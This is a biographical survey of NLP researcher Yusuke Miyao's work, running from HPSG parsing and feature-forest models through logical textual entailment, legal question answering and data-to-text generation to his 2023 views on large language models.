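# Yusuke Miyao: from parsing research to Japanese language models

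## Parsing research in Jun'ichi Tsujii's laboratory, to 2010

Yusuke Miyao (宮尾祐介) is a professor of computer science at the University of Tokyo. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can analyse, understand and produce human language. He now helps to run the tuning and evaluation work of LLM-jp, a project in which Japanese universities and companies jointly build open language models. He spent the first decade of his career on parsers, programs that compute the grammatical structure of a sentence.

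Miyao received his bachelor's degree in information science from the University of Tokyo in 1998. He received a master's degree in 2000, according to the speakers' page of the National Institute of Informatics' *Japanese Symposium on Open Large Language Models*. The university hired him as a research associate (助手) in 2001, and he received his doctorate in 2006. His title became assistant professor (助教) in 2007, and he stayed until 2010. His main collaborator was Jun'ichi Tsujii, a professor of computer science at Tokyo who by 2008 was also affiliated with the University of Manchester and Britain's National Centre for Text Mining.

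Miyao described how he came to parsing in *自然言語処理研究の厳しさと楽しさ* (2014), an essay on the rigours and pleasures of NLP research that he wrote when his parsing work won the Nagao award. His original motive, which he calls shallow, was to make machine translation good enough that nobody would need to learn English. Then he found that computers could not even parse properly. Somewhat discouraged, he turned to parsing English, and suspected that machine translation might never work decently during his research career.

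### What a deep parser computes

A sentence can have more possible structures than its readers notice. *Probabilistic disambiguation models for wide-coverage HPSG parsing* (Miyao and Tsujii, 2005) uses the stock example *He saw a girl with a telescope*. English grammar allows *with a telescope* to modify either *saw*, meaning that he looked through the telescope, or *girl*, meaning that she had it. A parser therefore needs a grammar to define the possible structures and a way to rank them.

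From the mid-1990s researchers used statistics to learn the ranking from text, and accuracy rose fast. But they did this mainly for fairly simple structures, such as trees of nested phrases or links from each word to the word it depends on. Older research had aimed for a "deeper" analysis that represented meaning, but had not managed to analyse real text accurately. In Miyao's account, deep parsing applied the statistical methods to that earlier goal.

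The sentence *He tried running* illustrates the difference. A deep parser should report three relations: *he* is the subject of *tried*, *running* is the object of *tried*, and *he* is also the subject of *running*. The third is easy to overlook because *he* is next to *tried* rather than *running*, but it is needed to work out who did what to whom. Linguists call these relations the sentence's predicate–argument structure.

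Miyao's grammar followed head-driven phrase structure grammar (HPSG), a theory that puts most grammatical information into detailed entries for words. The entry for *saw* in the telescope sentence records that it is a verb, that it needs a noun phrase as its subject and another as its object, and that the subject is the one who sees. The theory therefore needs only a few general rules, called schemas. One schema joins a verb to its object, another joins the result to a subject, and another attaches a modifier. Each entry is a nested table of attributes and values, and two phrases can combine only if their tables are compatible. *With* has one entry that modifies verb phrases and another that modifies nouns, which gives the sentence its two readings.

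### Deriving the grammar from a treebank

A few schemas are easy to write by hand, but the dictionary is harder, since a verb such as *saw* has several entries and a newspaper uses many thousands of words. Miyao, working with Tsujii and Takashi Ninomiya, therefore derived the entries from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences, many from the *Wall Street Journal*. Linguists had already marked the phrase structure of each sentence.

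The procedure reverses ordinary parsing. Hand-written heuristics first add to each tree the information that HPSG requires and the original annotation lacks, for instance that *he* is the understood subject of *running*. A program then applies the schemas to the finished tree. Because the tree is already known, the program can use them to work out what each word's entry must have contained. If a schema fails to apply, the added annotation was wrong and somebody has to revise it. Finally, the program collects the entries at the leaves and removes from each whatever is specific to that word or context.

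Miyao's report on an early grant, in the Japanese government's grants database KAKEN, gives the first results. On unseen text, the grammar had the right entry for more than 98% of words and could produce a fully correct tree for more than 75% of sentences. In Miyao and Tsujii (2008), *Feature Forest Models for Probabilistic HPSG Parsing*, the lexicon had the right entry for 99.09% of words, and for every word in 84.1% of sentences. The sentence figure is lower because test sentences averaged about twenty words, and a sentence counted only if the lexicon had the right entry for all of them.

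The converted trees were a second and arguably more valuable product. They form an HPSG treebank, which can be used to train the ranking component. In a talk at Google's Tokyo office, *Development of large-scale grammars through corpus construction*, Miyao (2010) presented the treebank as the final goal of grammar development. Yu, Miyao and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Chinese Treebanks for Corpus-oriented HPSG Grammar Development*, set out to choose a treebank from which to build a Chinese grammar in the same way.

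### Ranking the analyses: feature forests

Simple statistical parsers give each grammar rule a probability, estimated by counting how often the rule occurs, and multiply. This breaks down for HPSG. The tables of attributes impose agreements between distant parts of a sentence, so the rule choices are not independent, and probabilities from simple counting become inconsistent. Miyao and Tsujii instead used a log-linear (or maximum entropy) model, which scores a complete analysis t of a sentence s:

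p(t | s) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(t)) / Z(s)

Each fᵢ is a feature, usually a count of some pattern in the analysis, such as "a phrase headed by *with* modifies a verb phrase headed by *saw*". Training gives each feature a weight λᵢ, which is positive for patterns that tend to appear in correct analyses and negative for patterns that do not. Features may overlap freely, which is much of the model's appeal. The denominator Z(s) is the sum of exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ) over every analysis the grammar allows for s, so that the probabilities sum to one.

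Summing over all the analyses of a sentence is difficult because their number multiplies at every level of the tree. If a noun phrase has n analyses and the verb phrase beside it has m, the sentence they form has n × m. Miyao and Tsujii mention billions of structures for a single sentence. Training is harder still. To adjust a feature's weight, the program must compute the feature's expected count under the current model, averaged over all the analyses of each training sentence, and repeat this until the weights settle. Earlier work on HPSG had listed the analyses one by one, which limited it to small sets of short sentences.

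A feature forest avoids the listing by representing the analyses as a graph with two kinds of node. A conjunctive node stands for a piece of structure and carries its features, while a disjunctive node stands for a choice between pieces. In the telescope sentence, *saw a girl with a telescope* has two analyses, but both are verb phrases covering the same words, and nothing further up the tree depends on which is right. The graph therefore stores one choice with two alternatives and a single copy of everything above it.

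For example, suppose a sentence contains two independent ambiguities. The alternatives of the first have weights 3 and 1, and those of the second have weights 2 and 1, where a weight is the exponential of the summed λf for that alternative. The four complete analyses have scores 3 × 2 = 6, 3 × 1 = 3, 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1, which add up to Z = 12, so the best analysis has probability 6/12. Adding the weights within each ambiguity and multiplying the sums gives the same total, (3 + 1)(2 + 1) = 12, without building any complete analysis. With ten independent two-way ambiguities, there are 1,024 analyses, but the forest stores only 20 alternatives, and computing Z takes ten additions and nine multiplications.

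In a real forest the choices nest, so the program works upwards from the words. It adds the totals of the alternatives at each choice, and at each piece of structure it multiplies together the totals beneath it and the piece's own weight. The total at the top is Z. A second pass, downwards, computes for each piece the total weight of everything that could surround it. The probability that a piece belongs to the correct analysis is the product of its two totals divided by Z. In the small example, the alternative with weight 3 has an upward total of 3 and surroundings that total 2 + 1 = 3, so its probability is 9/12. Listing the analyses gives the same answer, (6 + 3)/12. These probabilities give the expected feature counts needed for training, and the amount of computation grows with the number of nodes in the graph instead of the number of trees. Computer scientists call this method of computing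 each partial result once and reusing it dynamic programming.

An HPSG phrase carries the predicate–argument relations of all the words inside it. The two readings of *saw a girl with a telescope* have different relations, so they cannot be packed together if those relations stay on the phrase. Miyao and Tsujii observed that once a predicate has all its arguments, later steps of parsing rarely need to look inside it again. They therefore store each completed relation in the node where it was completed and pass only the incomplete ones upwards. In *She ignored the fact that I wanted to dispute*, the verb *dispute* may be transitive, with *fact* as its object, in which case the parser passes its relation upwards until it reaches *fact*.

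The limitation is that each feature must fit inside one node. A feature that compares distant parts of a sentence needs nodes large enough to contain both parts, and in the extreme case the forest expands back into the full list of analyses. Miyao and Tsujii left open whether randomly sampling analyses might be a better tradeoff for such features.

They had published the algorithm in 2002. Stuart Geman and Mark Johnson independently found a similar one that year for a rival grammar theory. In 2001, John Lafferty and colleagues had introduced conditional random fields, a method for labelling sequences of words that became very widely used. Conditional random fields are the special case of feature forests in which the forest never branches below a piece of structure. Groups working on other detailed grammars also adopted feature forests.

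### How well Enju parsed

This work produced Enju, a parser that the Tsujii laboratory released to other researchers. Even with forests, training it required parsing the whole treebank. To save time, a crude preliminary model discarded each word's unlikely entries but always kept the correct one. When the preliminary model served only as a filter, the 2005 parser found just 23% of the correct relations. The only unlikely entries left in the training data were the correct ones, so the model learned to favour unlikely entries. Including the preliminary probabilities in the final score fixed this.

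For the 2005 paper, Miyao and Tsujii trained Enju on 33,574 *Wall Street Journal* sentences and tested it on a held-out section of the Penn Treebank. They counted a relation as correct only if the parser got the predicate, its type, the argument and the argument's role right. In sentences within a 40-word limit, 87.1% of the relations Enju reported were correct (precision), and it found 85.5% of the relations it should have found (recall). They described these as the first extensive results for a probabilistic HPSG on the Penn Treebank. The best setting in the 2008 article reached 87.7% precision and 87.2% recall, with every relation correct in 39.2% of sentences. The parser returned some analysis for 2,137 of the 2,144 test sentences.

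Further tests in the 2008 article, with a setting several times cheaper to train, show what those scores depended on:

| Condition (sentences under 40 words) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary model alone | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| Full model | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Full model, sentences whose words all have the right entry in the lexicon | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| Full model, remaining sentences | 75.6 | 74.0 |
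| Full model, with parts of speech assigned by a program | 83.9 | 82.8 |

The last row probably best reflects ordinary use, since parsers outside a laboratory don't receive hand-checked parts of speech. Gaps in the lexicon reduced accuracy at least as much. More training text would not have helped much, because the learning curve had already flattened.

Adding features on predicate–argument relations unexpectedly did not improve the model's accuracy. These features should have helped with cases such as the telescope, where grammar doesn't settle the attachment and the right reading depends on knowing that people see with telescopes. Miyao and Tsujii suspected that particular pairs of words occur too rarely in the training data for the model to learn from them. When they checked the errors in 100 sentences by hand, misattached prepositional phrases and misattached commas were the most common,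 with 32 each. They explained the prepositional phrase errors by noting that none of the model's roughly 600,000 features linked the modified word to the noun after the preposition, such as *saw* to *telescope*.

### Grammars that label themselves

Takuya Matsuzaki, another member of the Tokyo group, led a project that started from a simple kind of grammar, the context-free grammar. It has rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and the probabilistic version gives each rule a probability. The categories are too coarse because, for example, subjects are pronouns far more often than objects are, and a single "noun phrase" category cannot capture that difference. The best parsers of the day used finer categories, which their designers chose largely by trial and error.

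In *Probabilistic CFG with latent annotations*, Matsuzaki, Miyao and Tsujii (2005) used training data to divide grammatical categories into finer ones. Every category in a tree receives a hidden label, one of 16 in their largest models, so "noun phrase" becomes noun phrase 1 to noun phrase 16. The labels have no predefined meanings. Training starts from slightly random rule probabilities, calculates how likely each labelling of each training tree is, re-estimates the rule probabilities from those likelihoods, and repeats. The tree for *The cat grinned* has six labelled nodes and so 16⁶ possible labellings, nearly 17 million. Here too, dynamic programming sums over them without listing them.

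Parsing a new sentence is harder than training. The probability of a tree is a sum over labellings, and finding the tree with the largest sum is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The paper compared three approximations. When allowed a second or more per sentence, the most accurate one replaced the true distribution over trees with the closest distribution of a simpler form and chose the most probable tree under it.

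On sentences of up to 40 words, the method scored 86.6 on the usual measure, which combines precision and recall for phrases. Enju's figures are similar only by coincidence, since they measure relations between words. The score was about the same as that of a parser by Dan Klein and Christopher Manning that had required extensive manual work on its categories, and clearly below the score of about 90 for Eugene Charniak's parser. Because the hidden-label model also used the words, Matsuzaki and colleagues concluded that some of the information in Charniak's parser was hard to learn with their method.

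### Parsers put to work on biology papers

By 2008 there were many good parsers of English, but their scores could not be compared because each parser was tested against the relations defined by its own grammatical theory. In *Task-oriented Evaluation of Syntactic Parsers and Their Representations*, Miyao, Sætre and colleagues (2008) proposed measuring how much each parser helped with a practical task instead of scoring its parses. They chose protein interaction extraction, in which a program must decide whether a sentence from a biomedical abstract reports that two proteins named in it interact. In "IL-8 recognizes and activates CXCR1", the grammatical path from subject to verb to object connects the two names and is a strong clue that the proteins interact.

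They gave the same classifier the output of eight parsers, each in up to five formats. Two of the parsers were versions of Enju, and another was the Berkeley parser, which had adopted the hidden labels of Matsuzaki's method. The test material was 225 abstracts with 1,970 sentences. A classifier given only the words scored 51.1. With parsers trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, each in its best format, the scores ranged from 54.6 to 56.1, with Enju at 55.3.

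Parsing therefore helped, but the choice of parser made little difference. Retraining on 8,127 sentences from biomedical abstracts mattered more. A version of Enju adapted to biomedical text then scored highest of the single parsers, at 58.4, but a much simpler parser that only links words to one another scored 58.3 and processed the whole corpus in 111 seconds, compared with Enju's 821. For this task, at least, there is little evidence that deep analysis was worth the extra computing time. Miyao and colleagues declined to name a best parser based on a single application. They did find that parsers complement one another. Combining retrained Enju's predicate–argument relations with the output of Charniak and Johnson's parser gave 59.5, the best score in the study. An earlier system that did no parsing had reported 59.0 on the same abstracts, but the two groups prepared the data differently,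 so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Enju also became part of an English-to-Japanese translation system, the kind of program Miyao had originally wanted to build. By his account, it improved the system's accuracy a good deal. He had not expected parsing or translation to progress so far in ten years and called this a happy miscalculation. But in 2014 he wrote that machine translation still did not read naturally, and that parsers were much less accurate on text unlike their training data and in languages with no training data.

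## Meaning and inference at the National Institute of Informatics, 2010 to 2018

In 2010 Miyao left the University of Tokyo to become an associate professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), also in Tokyo. There his research shifted from the structure of sentences to their meaning. Parsing sentences one at a time does not show whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or make the same point in different words.

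With his first grant at NII, from 2010 to 2013, Miyao worked on a modest version of this problem for people searching computer science papers. He defined relations that commonly appear in abstracts, such as purpose, method and result, and built a training set of 100 labelled abstracts. A program trained on this set labelled 3,000 papers, and a prototype search engine used the labels to sort its results.

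### Textual entailment

By 2014 he was working on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. For example, a reader who accepts *Tropical storm Debby is blamed for deaths* will normally also accept *A storm has caused loss of life*.

A correct parse of both sentences is not enough to connect them. It shows that Debby is the object of *blamed* in one sentence and that a storm is the subject of *caused* in the other, but the two structures share only the word *storm*. A program also needs to know from word meaning that a tropical storm is a kind of storm, and that *deaths* and *loss of life* are paraphrases. Finally, it needs the background knowledge that people usually blame a storm for deaths because it caused them. This last step is not strictly logical, since people sometimes blame the wrong thing.

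### Inference by comparing sets

*Logical Inference on Dependency-based Compositional Semantics* (Tian, Miyao and Matsuzaki, 2014) takes its representation of meaning from a method for querying databases that Percy Liang and colleagues introduced in 2011. The method turns a sentence into a tree of content words, with labels on the links for roles such as subject and object. The tree for *students read books* is an instruction to take a table of who read what and keep the rows in which the reader is a student and the thing read is a book. If the tables list Mark and John as students, and record that Mark read the *New York Times* and John read *Ulysses*, only John's row remains, because the newspaper is not in the table of books.

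No database covers everything a text might mention, so Tian and colleagues kept the instructions and dropped the tables. Each word now stands for a set whose members nobody has to list, and *students read books* becomes a formula:

read ∩ (student_SUBJ × book_OBJ)

The × pairs every student as subject with every book as object, and the ∩ keeps the pairs that are also in *read*. The sentence is true if the resulting set is not empty. A sentence with *all* or *every* means instead that one set is contained in another, so *all men die* means that the set of men is contained in the set of things that die.

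Inference then consists of deriving new relations between sets from known ones. In the paper's main example the premises are *Mary loves every dog* and *Tom has a dog*, and the conclusion is *Tom has an animal that Mary loves*. Let D be the set of dogs, A the animals, L the things Mary loves and T the things Tom has. In this simplified notation, the proof runs as follows:

1. D ⊂ L, because Mary loves every dog.
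2. D ∩ T ≠ ∅, because Tom has a dog.
3. D ⊂ A, according to WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between English words.
4. D ⊂ A ∩ L, from lines 1 and 3. Every dog is an animal that Mary loves.
5. D ∩ T ⊂ A ∩ L ∩ T, from line 4.
6. A ∩ L ∩ T ≠ ∅, from lines 2 and 5, because a set that contains a non-empty set cannot be empty.

Line 6 is the conclusion. The program has about 30 such rules, all of the form "if these relations hold, so does this one". It can therefore start from the premises and keep adding whatever follows, which is far easier than proving theorems in ordinary predicate logic. The notation is less expressive than predicate logic, although Miyao later argued that it is enough for most sentences.

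Tian and colleagues used an off-the-shelf parser from Stanford, which links words to one another, instead of Enju. They then used hand-written patterns to convert its output into trees. The system considers only one reading of each sentence, so if the parser attaches a phrase wrongly, the formula is wrong too.

### Guessing the missing knowledge

The rules and WordNet are not enough to prove the loss of life from the statement about Debby. When a proof fails, the program looks for a paraphrase that would complete it. It compares the two trees and pairs paths between words, here the path from *blame* to *death* with the path from *cause* through *loss* to *life*. The ends of the paths must either be the outermost words of their trees or already have some meaning in common. *Blame* and *cause* qualify because what is blamed and what causes the loss are both storms.

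The program then scores the pair using word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. It adds the vectors for *blame* and *death*, then adds those for *cause*, *loss* and *life*. If the cosine of the angle between the two sums is above 0.4, it accepts the paraphrase and tries the proof again. The new knowledge covers only a tropical storm that is Debby and is blamed for death, so a doubtful paraphrase cannot be applied in other contexts.

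Tian and colleagues first tested the logic without WordNet or guessed paraphrases, on the part of the FraCaS problem set that deals with words such as *every* and *no*. The possible answers were yes, no and unknown. The system correctly answered 79.5% of the 44 problems with one premise and 80.0% of the 30 problems with several. A system by Mike Lewis and Mark Steedman had scored 70% and 50%, but a 2008 system by Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning had scored 97.7% on the single-premise problems.

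The PASCAL RTE data sets are closer to ordinary text. Half of their pairs are entailments, so a program that always answers "no" scores about 50%.

| Test set | Recall, logic and dictionary | Recall, with paraphrases | Accuracy, logic and dictionary | Accuracy, with paraphrases | Best accuracy among the other systems compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE2 | 9.8 | 66.5 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| RTE3 | 7.3 | 64.6 | 51.1 | 63.0 | 67.1 |
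| RTE4 | 5.2 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| RTE5 | 6.3 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |

The system could prove almost nothing without the paraphrases. With them it found more than half of the entailments but made more mistakes, and the share of its proofs that were right on RTE5 fell from 82.6% to 69.9%. Tian and colleagues called the system a proof of concept. It beat the best earlier result on RTE5 but trailed on RTE2 and RTE3.

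The similarity score was based on adding up word vectors, which ignores grammatical roles, so the program wrongly accepted *Italy beats Kazakhstan* as a consequence of *Italy is defeated by Kazakhstan*. Deep parsing, which Miyao had worked on earlier, is designed to capture this difference.

### Shared tests and university entrance exams

Most research on entailment used English text. To encourage work on Japanese, Miyao helped build test data and run a shared task at NTCIR, a series of workshops in which research groups try their systems on the same problems. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as a co-author of the organisers' overviews of the task in 2011, 2013 and 2014. He also entered systems with Ran Tian and others in 2013 and 2014. According to Miyao, many teams from Japan and abroad joined the task, and its data became the standard for research on Japanese entailment.

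University entrance exams were another source of test questions. NII's Todai Robot Project set out to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, and it funded Tian and colleagues' inference work. In 2012 Miyao published a paper on testing entailment systems with entrance exams. From 2013 to 2015 he helped organise an exam task at CLEF, a European evaluation workshop, and in 2014 he co-wrote an overview of the Todai project and its evaluation methods.

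A multiple-choice exam question can often be treated as an entailment problem, in which the program checks each option against a text. This works better when the text contains the answer. In *University Entrance Exams and Text Understanding*, Satoshi Sato described his work on the project's Japanese-language questions, which offered five options about a passage of 3,000 to 3,500 characters. His group correctly answered about half of the questions on essays but made almost no progress on those about fiction. Sato thought this was because the essay questions were about what the passage stated, while the fiction questions were about what it left unsaid. He added that a program could answer many of the essay questions without understanding the passage.

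### The bar exam

Legal questions require stricter reasoning. An item from Japan's 2017 bar exam, which Ken Satoh used in a 2023 talk, states that the time limit on claims involving inherited property cannot expire until the heir is known, even if there is already an administrator. Under Article 160 of the Civil Code, the limit cannot expire until six months after an heir is identified, an administrator is appointed or a bankruptcy order is made. The item is false because six months after the administrator's appointment is enough. But it shares most of its words with the article, so a program that compared vocabulary would probably judge it true.

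Satoh, a logic specialist at NII, studied at the University of Tokyo's law school from 2006 to 2009 and passed the bar exam in 2017. In *PROLEG*, he explained that his studies led him to develop a programming language for legal reasoning. A PROLEG program contains rules, which give the conditions for a conclusion, and exceptions to those rules. It applies them to a separate list of facts.

From April 2014 to March 2017, Satoh led a project to answer multiple-choice questions from the bar exam by combining PROLEG with language processing. KAKEN's *Combining natural language processing and logical reasoning to solve multiple bar exam* lists Miyao as one of three cooperating researchers and gives a budget of 14.8 million yen. In 2014, Miyao and Satoh published a paper on applying a logic-based entailment system to a bar exam competition.

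The team planned to parse each question, match the result to the terms in PROLEG's rules and use PROLEG to derive the answer. The answer would include an explanation of how it followed from articles or precedents, not just a yes or no. Matching was the difficult part because a question can describe a legal concept in many ways. In the first year, Satoh reported that the method worked when people made the links by hand. Machine learning was meant to generalise from those links, but the links varied so much that the team could not collect enough examples.

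By the final year, Satoh had given up on learning the links. The team instead used a question-answering system from the entrance exam project to find the person or thing in the text that filled each term in a PROLEG rule. The system found some of these in early experiments, but Satoh did not yet consider the method practical.

Neural networks later took over the task without any such links. Kiyota, Fujita and Kano examined their answers in COLIEE, a yearly contest on bar exam questions, and concluded that the systems scored well without yet reasoning correctly. (Yoshinobu Kano had been another of the cooperating researchers on Satoh's project.) In 2023 Satoh objected more broadly that systems that predict words from similar contexts cannot guarantee valid logic, which he considered fatal for legal judgments. Scores have risen a great deal since. Shin, in *自己検証 LLMによる日本司法試験短答式試験合格* (2026),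 reported the first language model to beat the official pass mark for the multiple-choice section in its real format. This shows that a program can pass without a hand-built theory of the law, but it does not answer Satoh's objection, because passing does not guarantee valid logic. Miyao and Satoh have since returned to the subject as co-authors of JBE-QA, a 2025 data set that breaks the exam's questions into separate true-or-false statements.

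### Awards and the 2014 essay

In June 2014 the Information Processing Society of Japan gave Miyao its Nagao Makoto Special Award for fiscal 2013 for his research on deep syntactic and semantic analysis and its applications. In his essay for the occasion, he was much more guarded about meaning than about parsing.

Miyao called semantic analysis far more chaotic than parsing. Formal semantics deals with logic, while other fields study the relations between words or how context changes what counts as a paraphrase. Sentences are also structurally ambiguous in more complicated ways than a parser has to handle. He left open whether anyone could make semantic analysis good enough for practical use. He found the field demanding because studying one strand of it alone rarely leads to innovative technology, but he enjoyed untangling its problems and finding something beautiful about language.

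In February 2015 the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) awarded Miyao its JSPS Prize for fiscal 2014. The citation, in JSPS's *第11回（平成26年度）日本学術振興会賞受賞者及び授賞理由*, mentions the public release of Enju, its use to analyse 18 million English-language life science papers and its adoption by research groups abroad. In March he and seven co-authors shared the Association for Natural Language Processing's Best Paper Award (First Place) for 2014, according to Institute of Science Tokyo's *Asst. Prof. Ryohei Sasano, et al. receive "Best Paper Award (First Place)"* (2015). Their paper examined how to annotate predicate–argument structure in Japanese text.

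### From text to images and data

Miyao's largest attempt to combine different strands of research was a project for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which ran from October 2013 to March 2017. It aimed to let programs reason over text together with other data, such as images, databases and measurements over time. In his final report, Miyao gave the example of the sentence "in many Asian cities, mobile network use is concentrated at night". A person with usage statistics for each city could check it, but no existing program could match the words to the numbers or write such a sentence from them. He proposed using the word trees from the entailment work as a common format for the text and the other data.

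To answer questions from databases, Miyao and Pascual Martínez-Gómez translated the questions into queries. *Which river does the Brooklyn Bridge cross?* has to become a search for the entry that the link "crosses" connects to "Brooklyn Bridge", which yields the East River. They used a tree transducer, a set of rules that rewrites one tree into another piece by piece, as some translation systems do. They had far less training data than translation researchers, so they learned the rewriting rules from example questions and matched words to database entries with a method that needed no labelled examples. Miyao reported that the rules were accurate even with little data. The project also translated an English set of test questions into Japanese, because nobody had done this kind of research in Japanese before.

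Images were harder because a picture has no words to start from. Training a program to describe pictures as graphs of linked words would take more examples than people could draw by hand, so Miyao and his colleagues parsed the captions in existing image collections. For example, the caption *The elephant walks towards the rope perimeter fence* gives a link from *walk* to its subject, *elephant*. They merged the parses of all the captions for a picture to produce its graph. A neural network then learned to predict each link from the image alone, and its graphs matched those from human captions about as well as graphs from different human captions matched each other. The same technique improved a video search system.

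The group also built a prototype that stored these graphs in an ordinary text search engine, so that users could search pictures as if they were documents. Because the graphs recorded relations, the search could distinguish pictures that involved the same words in different roles and handle negation. The work on video and stock market data reached only data collection and preliminary experiments.

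When the project began, Miyao knew little about fields outside language processing, and he judged that the image work had gone beyond the original plan. He still described the results as basic research that would need much higher accuracy for practical use. JST's evaluator praised the publications and urged him to choose a suitable application.

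## Professor at the University of Tokyo since 2018

Miyao returned to the University of Tokyo in 2018 as a professor in the Graduate School of Information Science and Technology, while keeping a post at NII. His page in the national grants database, the National Institute of Informatics' *Miyao Yusuke*, lists him as a professor at both institutions from 2018 to 2021 and again in 2026. The past posts listed there come from grant records, so the gap does not necessarily mean that he left NII.

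His laboratory studies sentence structure and meaning, large language models, and grounding, which links words to things outside language. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Students choose their own topics, but the group recommends basic research into the nature of language. According to its home page, *Natural Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the goal is to make computers understand language, which requires a clear understanding of how language works. One of the more abstract projects concerns emergent languages, the codes that programs develop when they have to communicate with each other. Ryo Ueda, Taiga Ishii and Miyao studied whether these codes have anything like words.

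The work on sentence structure continues Miyao's earlier research with another theory, combinatory categorial grammar, which also puts most grammatical information into the entries for words. Each entry pairs a grammatical category with a piece of logic. Combining the entries for *Every boy loves a girl* produces a formula:

∀x (boy(x) ⇒ ∃y (girl(y) ∧ love(x, y)))

It means that for every boy there is some girl he loves. According to dblp, Tu-Anh Tran and Miyao published a multilingual treebank for this grammar in 2022. They converted it from existing annotations, much as Miyao had earlier converted the Penn Treebank.

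The laboratory believes that large language models understand language at a human level but that their workings are a black box. It therefore develops ways to analyse and evaluate them, including llm-jp-eval, LLM-jp's scoring tool.

### Work for the Association for Computational Linguistics

Miyao and Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt were program chairs of the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main international society, in Melbourne. They were in charge of reviewing and selecting papers, and they edited the proceedings. They had received 1,045 long papers and 576 short ones by the submission deadline, according to the general chair, Claire Cardie (2018), in *2018Q1 Reports*. The program chairs asked the research community to nominate reviewers and area chairs, who supervise the reviewing in each subject, and about 70%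 of the 60 area chairs came from these nominations. In 2019 Miyao, Gurevych and three colleagues published a study of whether authors' replies to their reviewers matter.

ACL's members elected Miyao to the executive committee in 2020. He was its conference officer from 2021 to 2023, according to the society's newsletter, ACL (2023). The conference officer coordinates policy across the society's conferences, and Miyao's work included rules on awards, harassment and authors' name changes. In October 2022 he also became a founding member of the board that oversees ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing system.

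### Grounding: from stock prices to racing cars

Grounding links language to maps, images, measurements or databases. For example, analyzing the sentence "I want to go to Kasumigaseki" is not enough to find Kasumigaseki on a map. Miyao had begun work on grounding in the JST project, and from 2018 to 2020 he led a grant on formal representations of meaning that connect language and vision.

Much of his later work on grounding goes in the opposite direction, from data to text. His regular collaborators have been Hiroya Takamura of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, Ichiro Kobayashi of Ochanomizu University, and Hiroshi Noji. *Learning to Generate Market Comments from Stock Prices* (Murakami, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that wrote Japanese comments on the Nikkei share index. Such comments often contain numbers that are not in the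 price data, so the network wrote a placeholder for a calculation and the program then worked out the number. For example, if the index fell from its previous close of 14,612 yen to 14,508, the program could round the difference of 104 down and report a loss of more than 100 yen.

Sports commentators must decide when to speak as well as what to say, whereas the timing of a market comment is known. Ishigaki, Topić and colleagues addressed both decisions in *Generating Racing Game Commentary from Vision, Language, and Structured Data* (2021). They hired five regular video game players to race in the simulator Assetto Corsa and describe the races aloud in Japanese. The drivers commented on all 1,389 races as they drove, and in 1,084 of those races a second person also commented, watching from a virtual helicopter. The recordings total 226 hours and contain 129,226 utterances. The game also supplied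 telemetry, such as speed, steering angle and position on the track, about a hundred times a second.

At each second of a race, the system takes in the last ten seconds of video, at one frame per second, the telemetry for the same period and the previous utterance. Separate networks turn each kind of input into a list of numbers, and the program joins the lists. One network uses the combined list to decide whether to speak. It learned this from the moments when the human commentators started talking and from the midpoints of their silences. After seven seconds of silence, the program speaks anyway. When the program speaks, another network writes the utterance one character at a time.

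Ishigaki and colleagues tested the two decisions separately. For timing, they measured the average gap between when the system chose to speak and when the human spoke. For wording, they gave the system the human's timing and scored its output with BLEU, which measures, out of 100, how many short sequences the output shares with what the human said.

| Input | Timing error (seconds) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
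| None (always waits 3.46 seconds, the average pause) | 3.66 | – |
| Telemetry | 3.27 | 23.39 |
| Telemetry and previous utterance | 3.26 | 23.86 |
| Telemetry, previous utterance and video | 3.12 | 24.01 |
| Video only | – | 7.46 |

The timing was poor, and even the best version was off by nearly the length of an average pause. Video added little to either score. This mattered because human commentators often talked about the distance between cars, which the model's telemetry did not give directly. Where a human said the player was close behind the car ahead, the version without video generated a comment about the player accelerating on Turn 10. The system also repeated itself and wrongly placed the Nürburgring, which is in Germany, in Italy. BLEU is a weak check on such mistakes because it compares the output with a person's commentary rather than with the race.

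### The talk of May 2023

Miyao gave the fullest public statement of his views on language models on 12 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the slides, Miyao began with the definition of a language model, which assigns a probability to a sequence of words by predicting each word from those before it:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Older language models predicted the next word from only the last few words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word sequences and 10 quadrillion four-word sequences, so researchers could not just lengthen the context. These models also treated two spellings of the same word as unrelated. Neural networks dealt with both problems by representing words as vectors, so that similar contexts lead to similar predictions. The Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, also computes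 the relations between distant words directly.

His main claims rest on this definition. A language model produces text that looks as if a person wrote it, but it was not designed to state facts. It can still state many facts from its training text, but this knowledge is stored in the network's parameters and users cannot reliably retrieve it. Miyao concluded that factual accuracy is difficult to guarantee with the current principle alone. He added that language models were not designed to have feelings, emotions or a will, and that they probably do not understand and produce language in the same way as people. The point about feelings concerns design, so it leaves open whether a model could acquire anything like them through training.

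None of this made him pessimistic. He compared language technology to the first aeroplane, which had finally left the ground after much trial and error. Researchers could now ask why it flies, how it differs from a bird (in this analogy, a human being), what it is good for and how to make it fly better. Just as an aeroplane does not have to flap its wings, a program might use language well without working like a human mind. Miyao thought that much was still unknown about both language models and human understanding, and that success had made basic research more important.

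He already considered the models at least as good as people at understanding and producing language as an interface, and he proposed connecting them to other systems for other tasks. A search engine or database could supply facts, a specialised program could carry out tasks that need precision, and a robot could act in the physical world. He expected teaching to change little or become more effective, since people need critical thinking and expert knowledge to use the models well, but he thought some confusion over assessment was unavoidable.

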